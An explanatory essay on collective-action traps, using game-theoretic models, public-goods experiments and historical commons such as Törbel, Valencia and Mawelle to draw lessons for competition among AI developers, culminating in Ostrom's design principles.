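# Historical escapes from collective-action traps and their lessons for AI competition

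## Why competitors who act sensibly can all end up worse off

A collective-action trap is a situation in which each party's best individual choice leaves all of them worse off than joint restraint would. When there are many rivals, it is also called a multipolar trap. Familiar examples include fishing fleets that empty a sea, states that match each other's weapons and end up no safer, and governments that undercut each other's taxes. Some researchers see the same pattern among companies competing to build more capable artificial intelligence. Most of the theory comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, and its smallest case has two players.

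Suppose two factories make the same paint and sell it to the same buyers. Each owner can keep paying for ventilation, fire doors and inspections, or cut that spending and lower the price. If both keep paying, each earns 3 million a year. If only one cuts, it takes most of the orders and earns 5 million, while the other still pays for safety but has few customers and earns nothing. If both cut, both lower their prices, neither wins orders from the other, and fires and injury claims reduce each factory's earnings to 1 million.

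| | Rival keeps up safety | Rival cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep up safety** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Cut safety** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is the payoff to the owner choosing the row, and the second is the rival's. Cooperating means keeping up the spending, and defecting means cutting it. Game theorists label the four payoffs $T$ (the temptation to defect alone, 5), $R$ (the reward for joint cooperation, 3), $P$ (the punishment when both defect, 1) and $S$ (the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone, 0). Any game with $T > R > P > S$ is a prisoner's dilemma.

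### A single round

If an owner expects the rival to keep up safety, cutting it earns 5 instead of 3. If the owner expects the rival to cut, cutting earns 1 instead of 0. Cutting is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both owners cut, and each ends the year with 1 when both could have had 3. For this argument to work, each player has to know only his own payoffs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997). Neither owner has to be malicious, badly informed, or even suspicious of the other.

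Promises to keep up safety do not help by themselves, because they leave the payoffs in the table unchanged. An owner who fully believes the rival's promise still gains 2 by breaking his own. A fine of more than 2 on each factory that cut its safety spending would change the payoffs, making it better to keep up safety in both columns. But someone has to be able to impose the fine, and rival states, for instance, have no authority above them that can.

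In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times. The game got its name later, when the mathematician Albert Tucker explained it to psychologists with a story of two prisoners, each tempted to confess and convict the other. The word "cooperate" implies no approval here, because players who cooperate can harm others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists price setting by two dominant firms as an example, and there the firms cooperate by forming a cartel, which makes their customers pay more.

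### When the rival's good faith is the only obstacle

Suppose instead that a bad fire at either factory would lead the authorities to close both for months. If only one owner cuts safety spending, he still saves money, but he puts his own income at risk and does worse than if both had stayed careful.

| | Rival keeps up safety | Rival cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep up safety** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
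| **Cut safety** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Each owner now does best by matching the other's choice, whether that is to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable because neither owner gains by switching alone.

Which one the owners reach depends on what each expects. Let $p$ be the probability that the rival keeps up safety. Keeping it up earns $4p$ on average, and cutting earns $3p + 2(1-p)$. The first is at least as large as the second when

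$$4p \ge 3p + 2(1-p), \quad \text{that is, when } p \ge \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

An owner who thinks the rival is only slightly more likely than not to be careful should therefore still cut. Cutting is also the safer choice for an owner who has no information about the rival and assumes even odds. If both owners cut, they reach the worse of the two stable outcomes, which game theorists call risk-dominant.

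How competitors can escape depends on which of the two games they are playing. In an assurance game, credible information that the other side intends to cooperate can be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same information makes cheating more attractive, since cheating a cooperator yields 2 and cheating a cheat yields only 1. Modellers of the race to build advanced AI disagree about which game it resembles.

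### Playing again next year

Real factory owners compete in the same market year after year, so each can respond to a rival's safety cuts by withholding future cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each owner could follow a simple rule, known as Grim, of maintaining safety until the rival cuts it and then cutting it forever. This is the harshest retaliation available within the game, so if it cannot sustain cooperation, no milder rule can.

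Let $\delta$, the discount factor, be the weight between 0 and 1 that an owner gives to next year's income relative to this year's. Against a rival who follows Grim, cooperating for ever is worth

$$R + \delta R + \delta^2 R + \dots = \frac{R}{1-\delta}.$$

An owner who cuts gets $T$ once. After that the rival always cuts, the best reply is to cut as well, and the income is $P$ in every later year, for a total of $T + \delta P/(1-\delta)$. Cooperation is worth at least as much when

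$$\frac{R}{1-\delta} \ge T + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{which rearranges to} \quad \delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

With the factories' payoffs this is $(5-3)/(5-1) = 0.5$. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, derive the same condition in different notation. Cheating gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later year, and if each year counts half as much as the one before, those losses add up to exactly 2.

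The discount factor $\delta$ is patience multiplied by the probability that there will be a next round. An owner who values next year's income at 0.9 of this year's, but sees only an even chance that both factories will still be in business, has a discount factor of 0.45 and will cut. So even patient people can fail to cooperate, because the market is about to change hands or because one of them expects to win it outright.

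Cooperation is even harder to sustain when both players know which round is the last. In the final year there is no future cooperation to protect, so both cut. In the year before, both know this will happen whatever they do, so they have no reason to hold back and they cut then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the first. The argument is fragile because it requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is equally certain, and so on. In practice, people who play long games of fixed length behave much like people who do not know when the game will end, except in the last few rounds.

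The slower the detection, the longer a cheat can go on collecting 5. In the basic calculation, the rival finds out after one round. If it takes $k$ rounds, the cheat gains 2 in each of those rounds and loses 2 in every later one, and the condition becomes $\delta^k \ge 0.5$. Two rounds of delay raise the required discount factor to 0.71, four to 0.84 and ten to 0.93. Uncertain detection also raises it, to about 0.83 if each year of cheating has only a one-in-five chance of being discovered.

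This also means that more frequent inspection can make up for a lack of patience. Suppose the owners' yearly discount factor is 0.4, too low for cooperation if each learns of the other's conduct once a year. If they inspect each other every six months, the weight on the next half-year is the square root of 0.4, about 0.63, and restraint becomes possible even though the owners are no more patient. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) likewise makes the scope for cooperation depend on the information, rewards and punishments available to the players.

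Meeting the threshold makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because an owner who intends to follow Grim can't be sure that the rival won't cut from the start. At a discount factor of 0.75, two followers of Grim earn a discounted total of 12 each. A permanent defector earns 8 against a follower of Grim and 4 against another defector, and a follower of Grim who meets a permanent defector earns 3. Repetition has therefore turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each owner should start by cooperating if the other is likely enough to do the same. The required likelihood falls as owners give more weight to the future. It is one-fifth at a discount factor of 0.75, compared with one half at 0.6 and certainty at 0.5.

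Players in laboratory experiments cooperate more when the threshold for sustaining cooperation is met. In the experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled, players opened their seventh repeated game by cooperating 49 per cent of the time when it was met and 14 per cent when it was not. Even when it was met, about half still opened by defecting.

Permanent retaliation also has a drawback, because one misread invoice ends cooperation for good. A milder rule, tit for tat, is to cooperate first and then copy the other side's last move, but it also works badly when players make mistakes. If two players follow it and both make occasional mistakes, each mistake sets off a long chain of alternating reprisals. Over time their average income falls to that of players who choose at random, which with these payoffs is 2.25 a round instead of 3. More forgiving rules do better if mistakes are rare, but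 too much forgiveness invites exploitation.

### From two players to four

With more than two players, retaliation hurts players who cooperated as well as those who didn't. A simple game can illustrate this with numbers. Suppose four people each receive 20 tokens, and each can put any number into a common fund and keep the rest. Every token in the fund returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whether or not they contributed.

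Each contributed token returns 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the person who contributed it, who therefore loses 0.6. If all four people contribute everything, the fund holds 80 tokens and each person gets 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the three get 24 each, while the free rider gets 44, the same 24 plus the 20 he kept. Each person does best by contributing nothing, whatever the others do, but when all four do this, each ends up with 12 fewer tokens than if all had contributed everything.

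A partial agreement can be worth having for its members, even though an outsider gains more from it than they do. When three people contribute and one free rides, the contributors still finish with 24 each, more than the 20 they would have without any fund. If only two contribute, they finish with 16 each and would do better to stop. The private loss from contributing also grows with the size of the group if the fund still multiplies tokens by 1.6. When the result is divided among sixteen people, each contributed token returns 0.1 to its owner, and the private loss on it rises from 0.6 to 0.9.

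### Four forms of the trap

The common fund is a model of a public good, a benefit that everyone enjoys whether or not they helped pay for it, such as clean air or a flood wall. In the token game, the private loss from contributing is the same however many others contribute. But many real public goods provide little benefit until enough people contribute. Half a flood wall keeps out nothing, so a person whose contribution would complete it may gain by paying. Groups in this situation can settle at just enough contributors if each person can tell whether their share is decisive, but hardly anyone in a large group can tell.

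A common-pool resource, such as a pasture or a fishery, is also hard to fence off, but what one user takes is gone for the others. Say ten herders share a pasture. One more cow earns its owner 10 but does 15 worth of damage to the pasture, shared equally by all ten. The owner gains 8.5 and the group as a whole loses 5. If every herder adds a cow, each of them loses 5. The grass is better for whoever keeps grazing when others hold back, so in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the game, the temptation to defect grows as more people cooperate. An ungrazed pasture feeds nobody, so the users have to agree on how much grazing to allow and then on how to divide it, which can be harder.

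In a positional race, the reward depends only on rank. Suppose the two factories compete for a contract worth 10, which goes to whichever can deliver sooner. If neither pays for overtime, each has an even chance of winning and expects 5. If only one spends 3 on overtime, it wins the contract and keeps 7. If both spend 3, the chances are even again and each expects only 2. A limit that binds both equally would leave their ranks unchanged and save them both money, so it ought to appeal to both. But a small violation can decide the contest, so compliance needs close checking. The race may still benefit others, because the buyer gets the paint sooner. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (De Neufville, 2021) places AI races among the competitive situations in which individual and collective interests diverge.

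Governments are the usual remedy for traps among firms because they can set the rules, but they can fall into the same kind of trap when they compete for business that can move. Suppose two regions each host factories with a taxable profit of 100 and tax it at 20 per cent, so each collects 20. If one lowers its rate to 15 per cent and all the factories move there, it collects 30 and the other collects nothing. If both lower the rate, the factories stay put and each collects 15. The result is a race to the bottom, in which competitors keep lowering their standards because each fears losing business. With these figures, restraint requires a discount factor of at least two-thirds, which is higher than the paint makers needed. The threshold would be lower if fewer factories could move.

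### Hardin's claim and what would refute it

The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the trap its best-known form in "The Tragedy of the Commons", published in *Science* in 1968. He took the example of a shared pasture from William Forster Lloyd, who had lectured on overgrazing at Oxford in 1833, and applied it chiefly to human population growth. Hardin argued that each herder gains the full value of an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the damage, so they all keep adding animals until the pasture fails. He wrote that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." On this view, ruin follows unless an outside authority restrains the users or the resource passes into private ownership.

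Hardin later narrowed the claim in *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons* (1998). He called the omission of the word "unmanaged" the weightiest mistake in his original article, and allowed that a managed commons may work or fail. But he recognised only two kinds of management, socialism and private enterprise. The correction makes the claim safer but less informative, because if every commons that survives counts as managed for that reason, no case could contradict the statement that unmanaged ones collapse. Evidence can test only the assertion that no third kind of management exists.

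To refute the claim, a case would have to meet all of these conditions. Many people use the resource, and demand is high enough that unrestrained use would destroy it. A pasture with too few cows to damage it is not evidence either way. No government sets or enforces the limits, and nobody has divided the resource into private holdings. The resource has lasted through bad years as well as good ones. There is also some evidence that the users' own rules preserved it, such as records of fines or a decline after the rules lapsed.

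Hardin also made a more testable prediction. In an Econlib encyclopedia entry, he wrote that a single selfish user spoils a commons for everyone, because the others see themselves losing out and some of them then join in. The arithmetic of the token game does not support this, since three contributors still gain when a fourth person free-rides. Whether they would keep contributing depends on how people respond to being exploited. A commons that survived for generations despite some cheating would be evidence against Hardin's prediction. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later argued that users sometimes govern a commons successfully by themselves.

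## What sustains cooperation in laboratory experiments

Experimenters have run the token game many times for real money, usually with students at separate screens who never learn who else is in their group. Purely selfish players would contribute nothing. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) cites a survey of twelve such experiments in which participants gave 40 to 60 per cent of their tokens on average in the first rounds. By the last round, 73 per cent of the 1,042 participants gave nothing.

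### Why contributions decline

One explanation is that many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute as long as enough others do. *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) tested this by having 44 students in Zurich play the four-person token game. Each student filled in a table stating how much they would give if the other three gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token, and so on up to 20. To make the answers count, a die roll picked one member of each group, who had to follow their table once the other three had contributed. They played only once, so nobody could gain by encouraging the others to be generous later.

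Half of the students gave more when the others gave more. Only four of these 22 matched the others exactly, and most gave somewhat less. Thirteen students, about 30 per cent, gave nothing regardless of what the others gave. Six more roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more. The remaining three followed none of these patterns.

A mixture like this is enough to make contributions fall. Suppose three members of a group of four each give the average of what the other members gave in the previous round, and the fourth never gives anything. If the three start at 10 tokens, each gives 6.7 in the second round (the average of 10, 10 and 0), 4.4 in the third and about 0.3 in the tenth. Without the fourth member, all three would have kept giving 10. Real conditional cooperators also give somewhat less than the others' average, which speeds up the decline.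 Fischbacher and colleagues call this explanation tentative because it assumes that people's willingness to reciprocate stays the same from round to round.

The conditional cooperators in this example can respond to the free rider only by giving less, which hurts the other contributors just as much. Two players don't have this problem, but they still have to trust each other enough to start cooperating. In the repeated prisoner's dilemmas that Dal Bó and Fréchette reviewed, meeting the theoretical threshold for cooperation did not ensure that they would. Cooperation rates were high only where cooperating had the better expected payoff even for a player who seriously doubted that the other would cooperate.

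### Paying to punish

In larger groups, players need a penalty they can aim at one person. Fehr and Gächter gave 112 students this option. After each round, the students saw what every member of their group had contributed and could assign punishment points, each of which cut the target's earnings for that round by 10 per cent. The first point cost the punisher 1 token, and further points cost progressively more.

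Punishment at that price can make free riding less profitable than contributing. In the token game, a lone free rider earns 44 tokens instead of the 32 he would earn by contributing. If each of the three contributors spends 1 token on punishing him, he loses 30 per cent and ends up with 30.8. But a selfish contributor would not spend the token, especially on someone he will not meet again, so standard theory predicts that the option to punish will make no difference.

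The option to punish made a large difference to cooperation. All the students played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and the punishment rounds came first in some sessions and last in others. Some students stayed in the same group of four, while others moved to a new, randomly drawn group after every round.

| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | No punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
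| Reshuffled groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Reshuffled groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the last round in the fixed groups, 82.5 per cent of the students contributed everything they had when punishment was possible, while 53 per cent of the same students contributed nothing when it was not. The further a student's contribution fell below the others' average, the more the others punished that student. Punished students usually understood why, and in the fixed groups they contributed more in the next round in 89 per cent of cases.

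Without punishment, the students also saw only the group's total, not what each person gave. This does not seem to explain the result. In the longer working-paper version, Fehr and Gächter (1999) mention extra sessions that revealed individual contributions without allowing punishment, and people gave no more than when they saw only the total. They also report that free riding made contributors angry, which may be why people punished strangers at their own expense.

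The higher contributions took time to make up for the cost of punishment. Fixed groups earned more with punishment than without it from the fourth round onward, but reshuffled groups did so only in the last two rounds. In a shorter game, both kinds of group would have earned more without the option to punish. Students had to punish often at first, before the threat alone was enough to keep contributions high.

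### Talk, with and without sanctions

Theory also gives little weight to promises that nobody can enforce. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, compared talk alone, sanctions alone and the two together in a game about a common-pool resource. *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom 2002) describes the set-up used in this line of experiments, in which eight people each divided their tokens between a shared resource and an alternative with a fixed return. The group would earn the most by putting a total of 36 tokens into the resource. If each player considered only their own earnings, the group would put in 64, and the resource would yield 39 per cent of its maximum.

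The table gives average yields when each player had 25 tokens, enough to do serious damage. The second column shows yields minus what players spent on sanctions and lost in fines.

| | Yield, per cent of the best possible | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no sanctions | 21 | 21 |
| Sanctions only | 37 | 9 |
| One discussion | 55 | 55 |
| Discussion before every round | 73 | 73 |
| One discussion, imposed sanctions | 85 | 67 |
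| Discussion, then a vote for sanctions | 93 | 90 |

When players could not talk to one another, they fined each other so much that they ended up poorer than with no sanctions. Some players seem to have taken revenge on those they suspected of fining them earlier. Players who had talked first could use fines to enforce a limit they had agreed on. Groups that voted for sanctions broke their agreements only 4 per cent of the time, but this may be partly because they were more cooperative to begin with.

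Discussion did more than help the players work out the best plan. When one experimenter told the players which joint strategy would earn the most, their behaviour changed for a single round and then went back. In other experiments, computer chat raised cooperation nearly as much as meeting face to face, while exchanging proposed numbers had almost no effect. People seem to need a chance to make promises and to complain when someone breaks them.

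Talking sustains cooperation less well when players can gain more by cheating. Ostrom reports that players who could talk before every round reached 99 per cent of the best possible yield when they had 10 tokens each, but only 73 per cent when they had 25. In the 25-token case, 13 per cent of their decisions broke the agreement. She compares the two cases to farmers cutting a forest with handsaws and with chain saws.

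Researchers still disagree about whether punishment adds anything to discussion. In *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, punishment raised neither cooperation nor yields, whether or not players could talk, while discussion alone worked well. That experiment used a resource whose return per token changes with total use. In the simpler token game, every extra token helps the group, so anyone who gives fewer than 20 is clearly holding back. When the group does best at an intermediate total, players may find it harder to agree on who deserves punishment.

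### Moving to the group with sanctions

Sanctions can also spread because people move to groups that have them. In 2006 Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let 84 people choose, before each round, between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and one whose members could not. At first people tended to avoid the group with sanctions, but over the following rounds everyone moved to it and contributed heavily.

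Seven European laboratories later repeated the experiment exactly, with 1,008 participants. Five reproduced the original result on every criterion fixed in advance. In the other two, sanctions still had an advantage, but a weaker one. So the finding is solid for European participants who can change groups freely. It may not extend to rivals who share one fishery or one market, because they have no second group to move to.

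### When punishment goes wrong

In Zurich people mostly punished those who gave too little. When researchers ran a similar experiment in 16 cities around the world, participants in some cities punished generous contributors about as much as free riders. In several cities this cancelled the benefit of allowing punishment. Punishing generous contributors was more common in countries with weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation. Free riders who do it may be taking revenge for earlier fines, or may resent people whose generosity makes them look bad.

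Most of these experiments also gave every player a perfect record of what the others did. If each contribution instead had a one-in-ten chance of showing up as nothing, a group of four who all contributed in full would appear to have at least one free rider in about a third of the rounds. Attila Ambrus and Ben Greiner studied this problem in 2012 with long repeated games. Stronger punishment raised players' earnings when they saw contributions accurately. When they saw them with error, punishment of ordinary strength left them worse off than having none. Severe punishment did raise contributions, but after paying for it, players earned about as much as they would have without any punishment.

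Players are also tempted to leave punishment to others, because those who contribute but never punish still benefit from punishment that others pay for. Members can instead pay in advance into a fund that fines free riders, much as taxpayers support a police force. In one experiment, such funds became established only when they also fined people who had not paid into them. Punishment by individuals survived better than the experimenters had expected, even though players could leave it to others.

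Most of this evidence comes from groups of four to twelve people. According to *Mutual Monitoring in Teams* (2006), most explanations of why peers succeed in policing one another assume either a small group or accurate information about each member. The paper offers a model that needs neither, as long as enough people are willing to punish free riders at their own expense. Ostrom lists the effect of group size as an unsolved theoretical puzzle.

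One reason to expect trouble in large groups is that they are more likely to include free riders. If 30 per cent of people never contribute, a random group of four has a 24 per cent chance of containing none of them, and a group of sixteen has a 0.3 per cent chance. A small group may therefore be lucky enough to manage without sanctions, but a large one needs a way to cope with free riders.

### Avoiding a disaster

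In the experiments described so far, each extra token or cow makes a small difference, but sometimes the damage comes all at once, as when a fish stock collapses. Suppose ten people hold 20 tokens each, and each will lose 15 unless the group pays in at least 100. If nine have paid 10 each, the tenth can save 15 by paying 10. Everyone paying 10 is therefore stable, and so is everyone paying nothing, since no one can reach 100 alone. This is an assurance game, in which the players mainly need to agree on who pays what.

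If the required total could instead be any whole number from 81 to 120, all equally likely, each token the group pays beyond 80 lowers the chance of disaster by one in forty. That reduction is worth 0.375 tokens to the person paying and 3.75 to the whole group. The group would gain by paying 120, but each member does better by paying nothing, so the game is again a prisoner's dilemma. If the range is only 96 to 105, each token in that narrower range is worth 1.5 to whoever pays it, and full payment becomes stable again.

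Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this reasoning in 2012 in an experiment modelled on climate negotiations, with groups of ten. When players knew the threshold for disaster, fear of crossing it usually led them to pay enough to avoid it. Uncertainty about how much the disaster would cost them did little harm to cooperation, but cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where the threshold lay, even though they all knew that a disaster was possible and would be expensive. A warning that something terrible will happen at some unknown point may therefore do little to change rivals' behaviour, and research that locates the danger more precisely could do more.

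### From students to firms and states

The students in Zurich earned about 32 dollars for two hours' work, including a show-up fee. Such experiments isolate causes well because the experimenter can change one rule and leave the rest alone. They also show that some people will give up money to punish a cheat. Conditional cooperation also appears outside the laboratory. Donors to charity, for example, give more on average when they know that many others have given. We can't infer from this evidence how large the same effects would be among companies or governments.

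Firms and states face larger stakes than students, and they also decide through boards, cabinets and committees, which could make them either more calculating or more careful. In one set of experiments, teams did better than individuals when sanctions were available, because they punished low contributors more consistently. But competition may make sanctions work less well. When experimenters made groups compete, members became strongly hostile to outsiders, even though the cost and effect of punishment stayed the same. A company also profits when its rival is weaker, so it may be glad to punish, and the rival has reason to suspect that the penalty is an attack.

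In the laboratory, the experimenter also reports contributions truthfully, collects every fine and ensures that players can retaliate with nothing worse than deducting points. Rivals outside the laboratory have to arrange these conditions themselves. The threshold result depends less on these conditions, and less on temperament, because it follows from the payoffs and should hold for any player who weighs costs against benefits. Spending money to punish a stranger depends on anger, which a finance director may not feel or may not be allowed to act on.

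## Rules made and policed by the users of a commons

Hardin recognised only two ways of managing a commons, government control and private ownership. In *Governing the Commons*, Elinor Ostrom (1990) described a third, in which the users write the rules, watch one another and punish violations. She drew mostly on other researchers' field studies, and some of the arrangements she described had lasted for centuries. Critics also say Hardin confused common property with open access, as Pedrazzini, Gurtner and colleagues (2025) recount in *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*. Anyone could graze animals on Hardin's pasture, whereas common property is shared by a group that can keep others out.

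### The cows of Törbel

Törbel is a village of about 600 people on a steep mountainside in the Swiss canton of Valais. Families own their hayfields and gardens privately, but they hold the forests and the high summer pasture, called the alp, in common. In 1483 the residents founded an association to regulate the common land. Only citizens of the village could use this land, and a stranger who bought a field in Törbel got no grazing rights unless the members admitted him.

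A 1517 rule bars citizens from sending more cows to the alp than they can feed through the winter, and villagers were still enforcing it in the 1970s. Winter hay comes from private fields, so a family can't enlarge its share by buying cows in spring. Nobody has to measure the grass or negotiate quotas. The rule limits grazing only indirectly, since the valley could in principle grow hay for more cows than the alp can support, but the alp has stayed productive for centuries.

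Quotas are easy to check because all the cows go up to the pasture together, in the care of hired herdsmen. Someone has to count them anyway, since each family's share of the summer's cheese depends on how many cows it sent. A family that hid an extra cow from the count would get no cheese for it. A local official fines those who exceed their quota and keeps half of the fines.

Easy detection also lets a smaller fine deter cheating. In the earlier example of ten herders, an extra cow gained its owner 8.5. Any fine above 8.5 will deter him if he is certain to be caught, but the fine has to exceed 85 if the chance of being caught is only one in ten.

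### Taking turns with water in Valencia

Farmers around Valencia, on Spain's dry Mediterranean coast, depend on the Turia River, whose flow varies greatly from year to year. In 1435, 84 irrigators from two of its canals met in a monastery to approve written rules, some of them based on much older customs. Water rights are tied to the land. Fields already irrigated before the Christian reconquest of 1238 are entitled to water in proportion to their size, while other fields get it only in times of abundance, if at all.

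In an ordinary dry season, the farmers along a channel take turns drawing water, from the head to the tail. When the water arrives, a farmer opens his gate and takes what his crops need, provided he wastes none. If he isn't ready, he waits for the next round. In a severe drought, officials give priority to the crops that need water most and limit how long each farmer may take it.

The farmers on each canal elect a chief executive, the syndic, who must farm land on that canal himself. He employs guards, and farmers waiting their turn also watch those ahead of them. Every Thursday the syndics of seven canals hold a court outside the cathedral, without lawyers. Farmers can also use it to challenge the guards or a syndic. The syndic whose canal is in dispute takes no part in the decision.

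Medieval records from Castellón, an irrigation area with much the same structure, list 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486, most for a few pennies or less. About 200 a year were for taking water illegally. Roughly 1,000 households had a turn about every two weeks, which gave them some 25,000 opportunities for theft a year, so Ostrom estimates a violation rate of 0.8 per cent. Guards must have missed some thefts, but even at four times that rate, farmers would have obeyed the rules 97 per cent of the time.

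Both cases count against Hardin. Many people shared a scarce resource through good and bad years without dividing it into private holdings, and no outside government did the daily enforcement. The Castellón records also contradict his prediction that one selfish user spoils a commons for everyone. In 1486 one man faced 13 accusations of water theft, yet the number and kinds of offences that year were much the same as in 1443.

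### Too many nets at Mawelle

In Mawelle, a fishing village in southern Sri Lanka, good rules for sharing were not enough. Fishermen worked from the beach with nets half a mile long. The beach had room for only two nets at a time, so they followed a sequence that gave each net a turn at both fishing sites and at dawn, when catches were usually largest. The anthropologist Paul Alexander spent two years in the village and never saw a quarrel over whose turn it was.

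The problem was too many nets. Each net had eight owners, so with 20 nets, one share earned 1/160 of the year's catch. If a man's two sons divided his share, each got 1/320. If one son kept the whole share and the other joined in building a twenty-first net, each got 1/168. Once the beach was in full use, another net added nothing to the total catch, so the sons' gain came out of their neighbours' income. Twenty to thirty nets would have been enough, but by 1971 there were about a hundred, and the average net went into the water seven times that year.

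A 1933 law limited the number of nets, but officials did not consistently enforce it. In the 1960s two faction leaders used political connections to register 24 more nets. The other owners tried to exclude these by restarting the sequence before the new nets' turn came. In 1966 this led to a brawl at sea, and police stayed for weeks to ensure the new nets got their turns. Mawelle's rules suited the beach and its users watched one another, but it lacked an enforceable limit on entry, a forum for changing the rules, an easy way to settle disputes, and official respect for the villagers' right to govern the fishery.

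### Eight design principles

The detailed rules in the long-lived cases differ too much to explain their success, so Ostrom looked for broader features the cases shared. She found seven, plus an eighth that applies to larger systems.

| Design principle | The problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| 1. Everyone knows where the resource ends and who may use it. | Outsiders could take whatever the members save, so saving would not pay. |
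| 2. The rules suit local conditions, and what users contribute is related to what they take. | People resist rules that waste the resource or make them pay for others' gains. |
| 3. Most people who live under the rules can help to change them. | Conditions change, and distant rule-makers may not notice. |
| 4. Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users. | Nobody wants to hold back while others cheat, and unsupervised guards may slack. |
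| 5. Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness and context of the offence. | A harsh penalty for one lapse can turn a cooperative member against the system. |
| 6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply. | People bend vague rules, and honest mistakes can look like cheating. |
| 7. The government respects the users' right to make rules. | Anyone who dislikes a local rule could otherwise ask officials to overturn it. |
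| 8. In large systems, small groups sit inside larger ones, each with its own tasks. | Farmers on one ditch cannot settle a conflict between whole canals. |

Ostrom called her list of principles speculative and did not claim that every one was necessary. The principles also depend on one another. For example, closing a pasture to outsiders achieves little if members can still graze as many cows as they like.

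### Why users bother to watch

Monitoring is a public good, so each user has an incentive to leave it to others. Ostrom argued that well-designed rules make monitoring easy and reward those who do it. For example, when farmers take turns drawing water from a canal, the farmer whose turn is ending would like to run late, and the next would like to start early. Both are already at the canal, so each deters the other without extra effort.

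Rewards for catching violators also help. At Castellón, a third of each fine went to the accuser. In Japanese mountain villages, guards called detectives patrolled the common land on horseback and kept the cash and sake they collected from violators. Users could also dismiss guards who did their job badly.

Watching also tells users whether others are complying. A user who complies only if others do needs to know this, so even a patrol that finds no violations is useful to him. But the benefit is smaller if he can learn the same thing from his neighbours, and it probably isn't enough to motivate users to police full-time. The farmers at Castellón paid guards, who brought about two-thirds of the cases.

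### Why small fines can work

The low fines are more puzzling, because stolen water could be worth far more than a few pennies during a drought. Ostrom argues that most offenders normally obeyed the rules but had run into unusual trouble. A small fine stopped the theft, damaged the offender's reputation and reminded him that others were watching. A ruinous fine would have made him resentful and less willing to obey in future.

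In the Japanese village of Hirano, a detective once found thirty people, including heads of leading families, cutting poles on land that was still closed. They needed the poles to save their vegetables and thought the headman had set the opening date too late. Their penalty was a donation to the village school. A severe punishment would have brought the village's rules into conflict with many of its leading families over what may have been the headman's mistake.

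Graduated penalties also limit the damage from wrongful convictions. Suppose each honest farmer has a one-in-ten chance of being wrongly convicted each year. Expelling farmers after one conviction would remove 65 per cent of the honest ones within ten years, while expelling them after three would remove only 7 per cent.

Small fines still need to be backed by heavier penalties. Villages in Japan could confiscate an offender's tools and horses, and in the worst cases banish him. Users may also have to tighten enforcement when a single violation could do great harm. During a severe drought in the village of Shiwa, even the guards were tempted to break the dikes, so all the adult men patrolled together every night.

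### Testing the principles

Ostrom chose her long-lived cases because they had lasted, so the features they shared might be coincidental or just as common among failures. She therefore compared them with failed and fragile cases. None of the failures had more than three of her eight design principles, but she had derived those principles from the successes and scored all the cases herself.

Her best comparison is of the groundwater basins under Los Angeles before and after their users organised. Landowners, cities and water companies were pumping out water faster than rain replaced it, which risked letting in seawater. At first, the basins met only two of the eight principles, in that courts could settle disputes and users had a recognised right to organise. The users later formed associations, negotiated water rights through the courts and set up a district to replenish the water. They ended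 up meeting all eight principles and brought the overuse under control. Comparing the same basins rules out differences in geology as an explanation, though much else changed in the meantime.

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-Based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) was the broadest early test. It examined 91 studies and found the principles well supported. It also split three of them in two, for example separating the boundaries of the resource from the boundaries of the group, because one can be clearly defined when the other isn't. The reviewers were colleagues of Ostrom's, and the 91 studies aren't a random sample of commons because they cover only cases that other researchers had chosen to write up.

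The principles may work together in ways that counting them one at a time misses. *Explaining success and failure in the commons* (Baggio, Barnett and Perez-Ibara, 2016) compared combinations of principles across 69 irrigation systems, fisheries and forests. Clear limits on membership mattered most for resources that move, such as fish, while monitoring mattered more for those that stay in place, such as forests. Rules suited to local conditions and benefits proportional to contributions were important for every kind of resource.

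Most of these studies observed each commons only once, so they can't easily tell whether good rules preserved the resource or a healthy resource made good rules easy to keep. *Achieving long-term success in irrigation commons* (Frey and Pokharel, 2026) uses surveys of 218 Nepalese irrigation systems taken 16 to 37 years apart. Ostrom's team collected the first round, and 88 per cent of the systems survived to the second. Survival was associated with fair rules, regular meetings and occasional outside help. The systems that performed best were managed by the farmers themselves, had leaders who used the water, and received some outside support.

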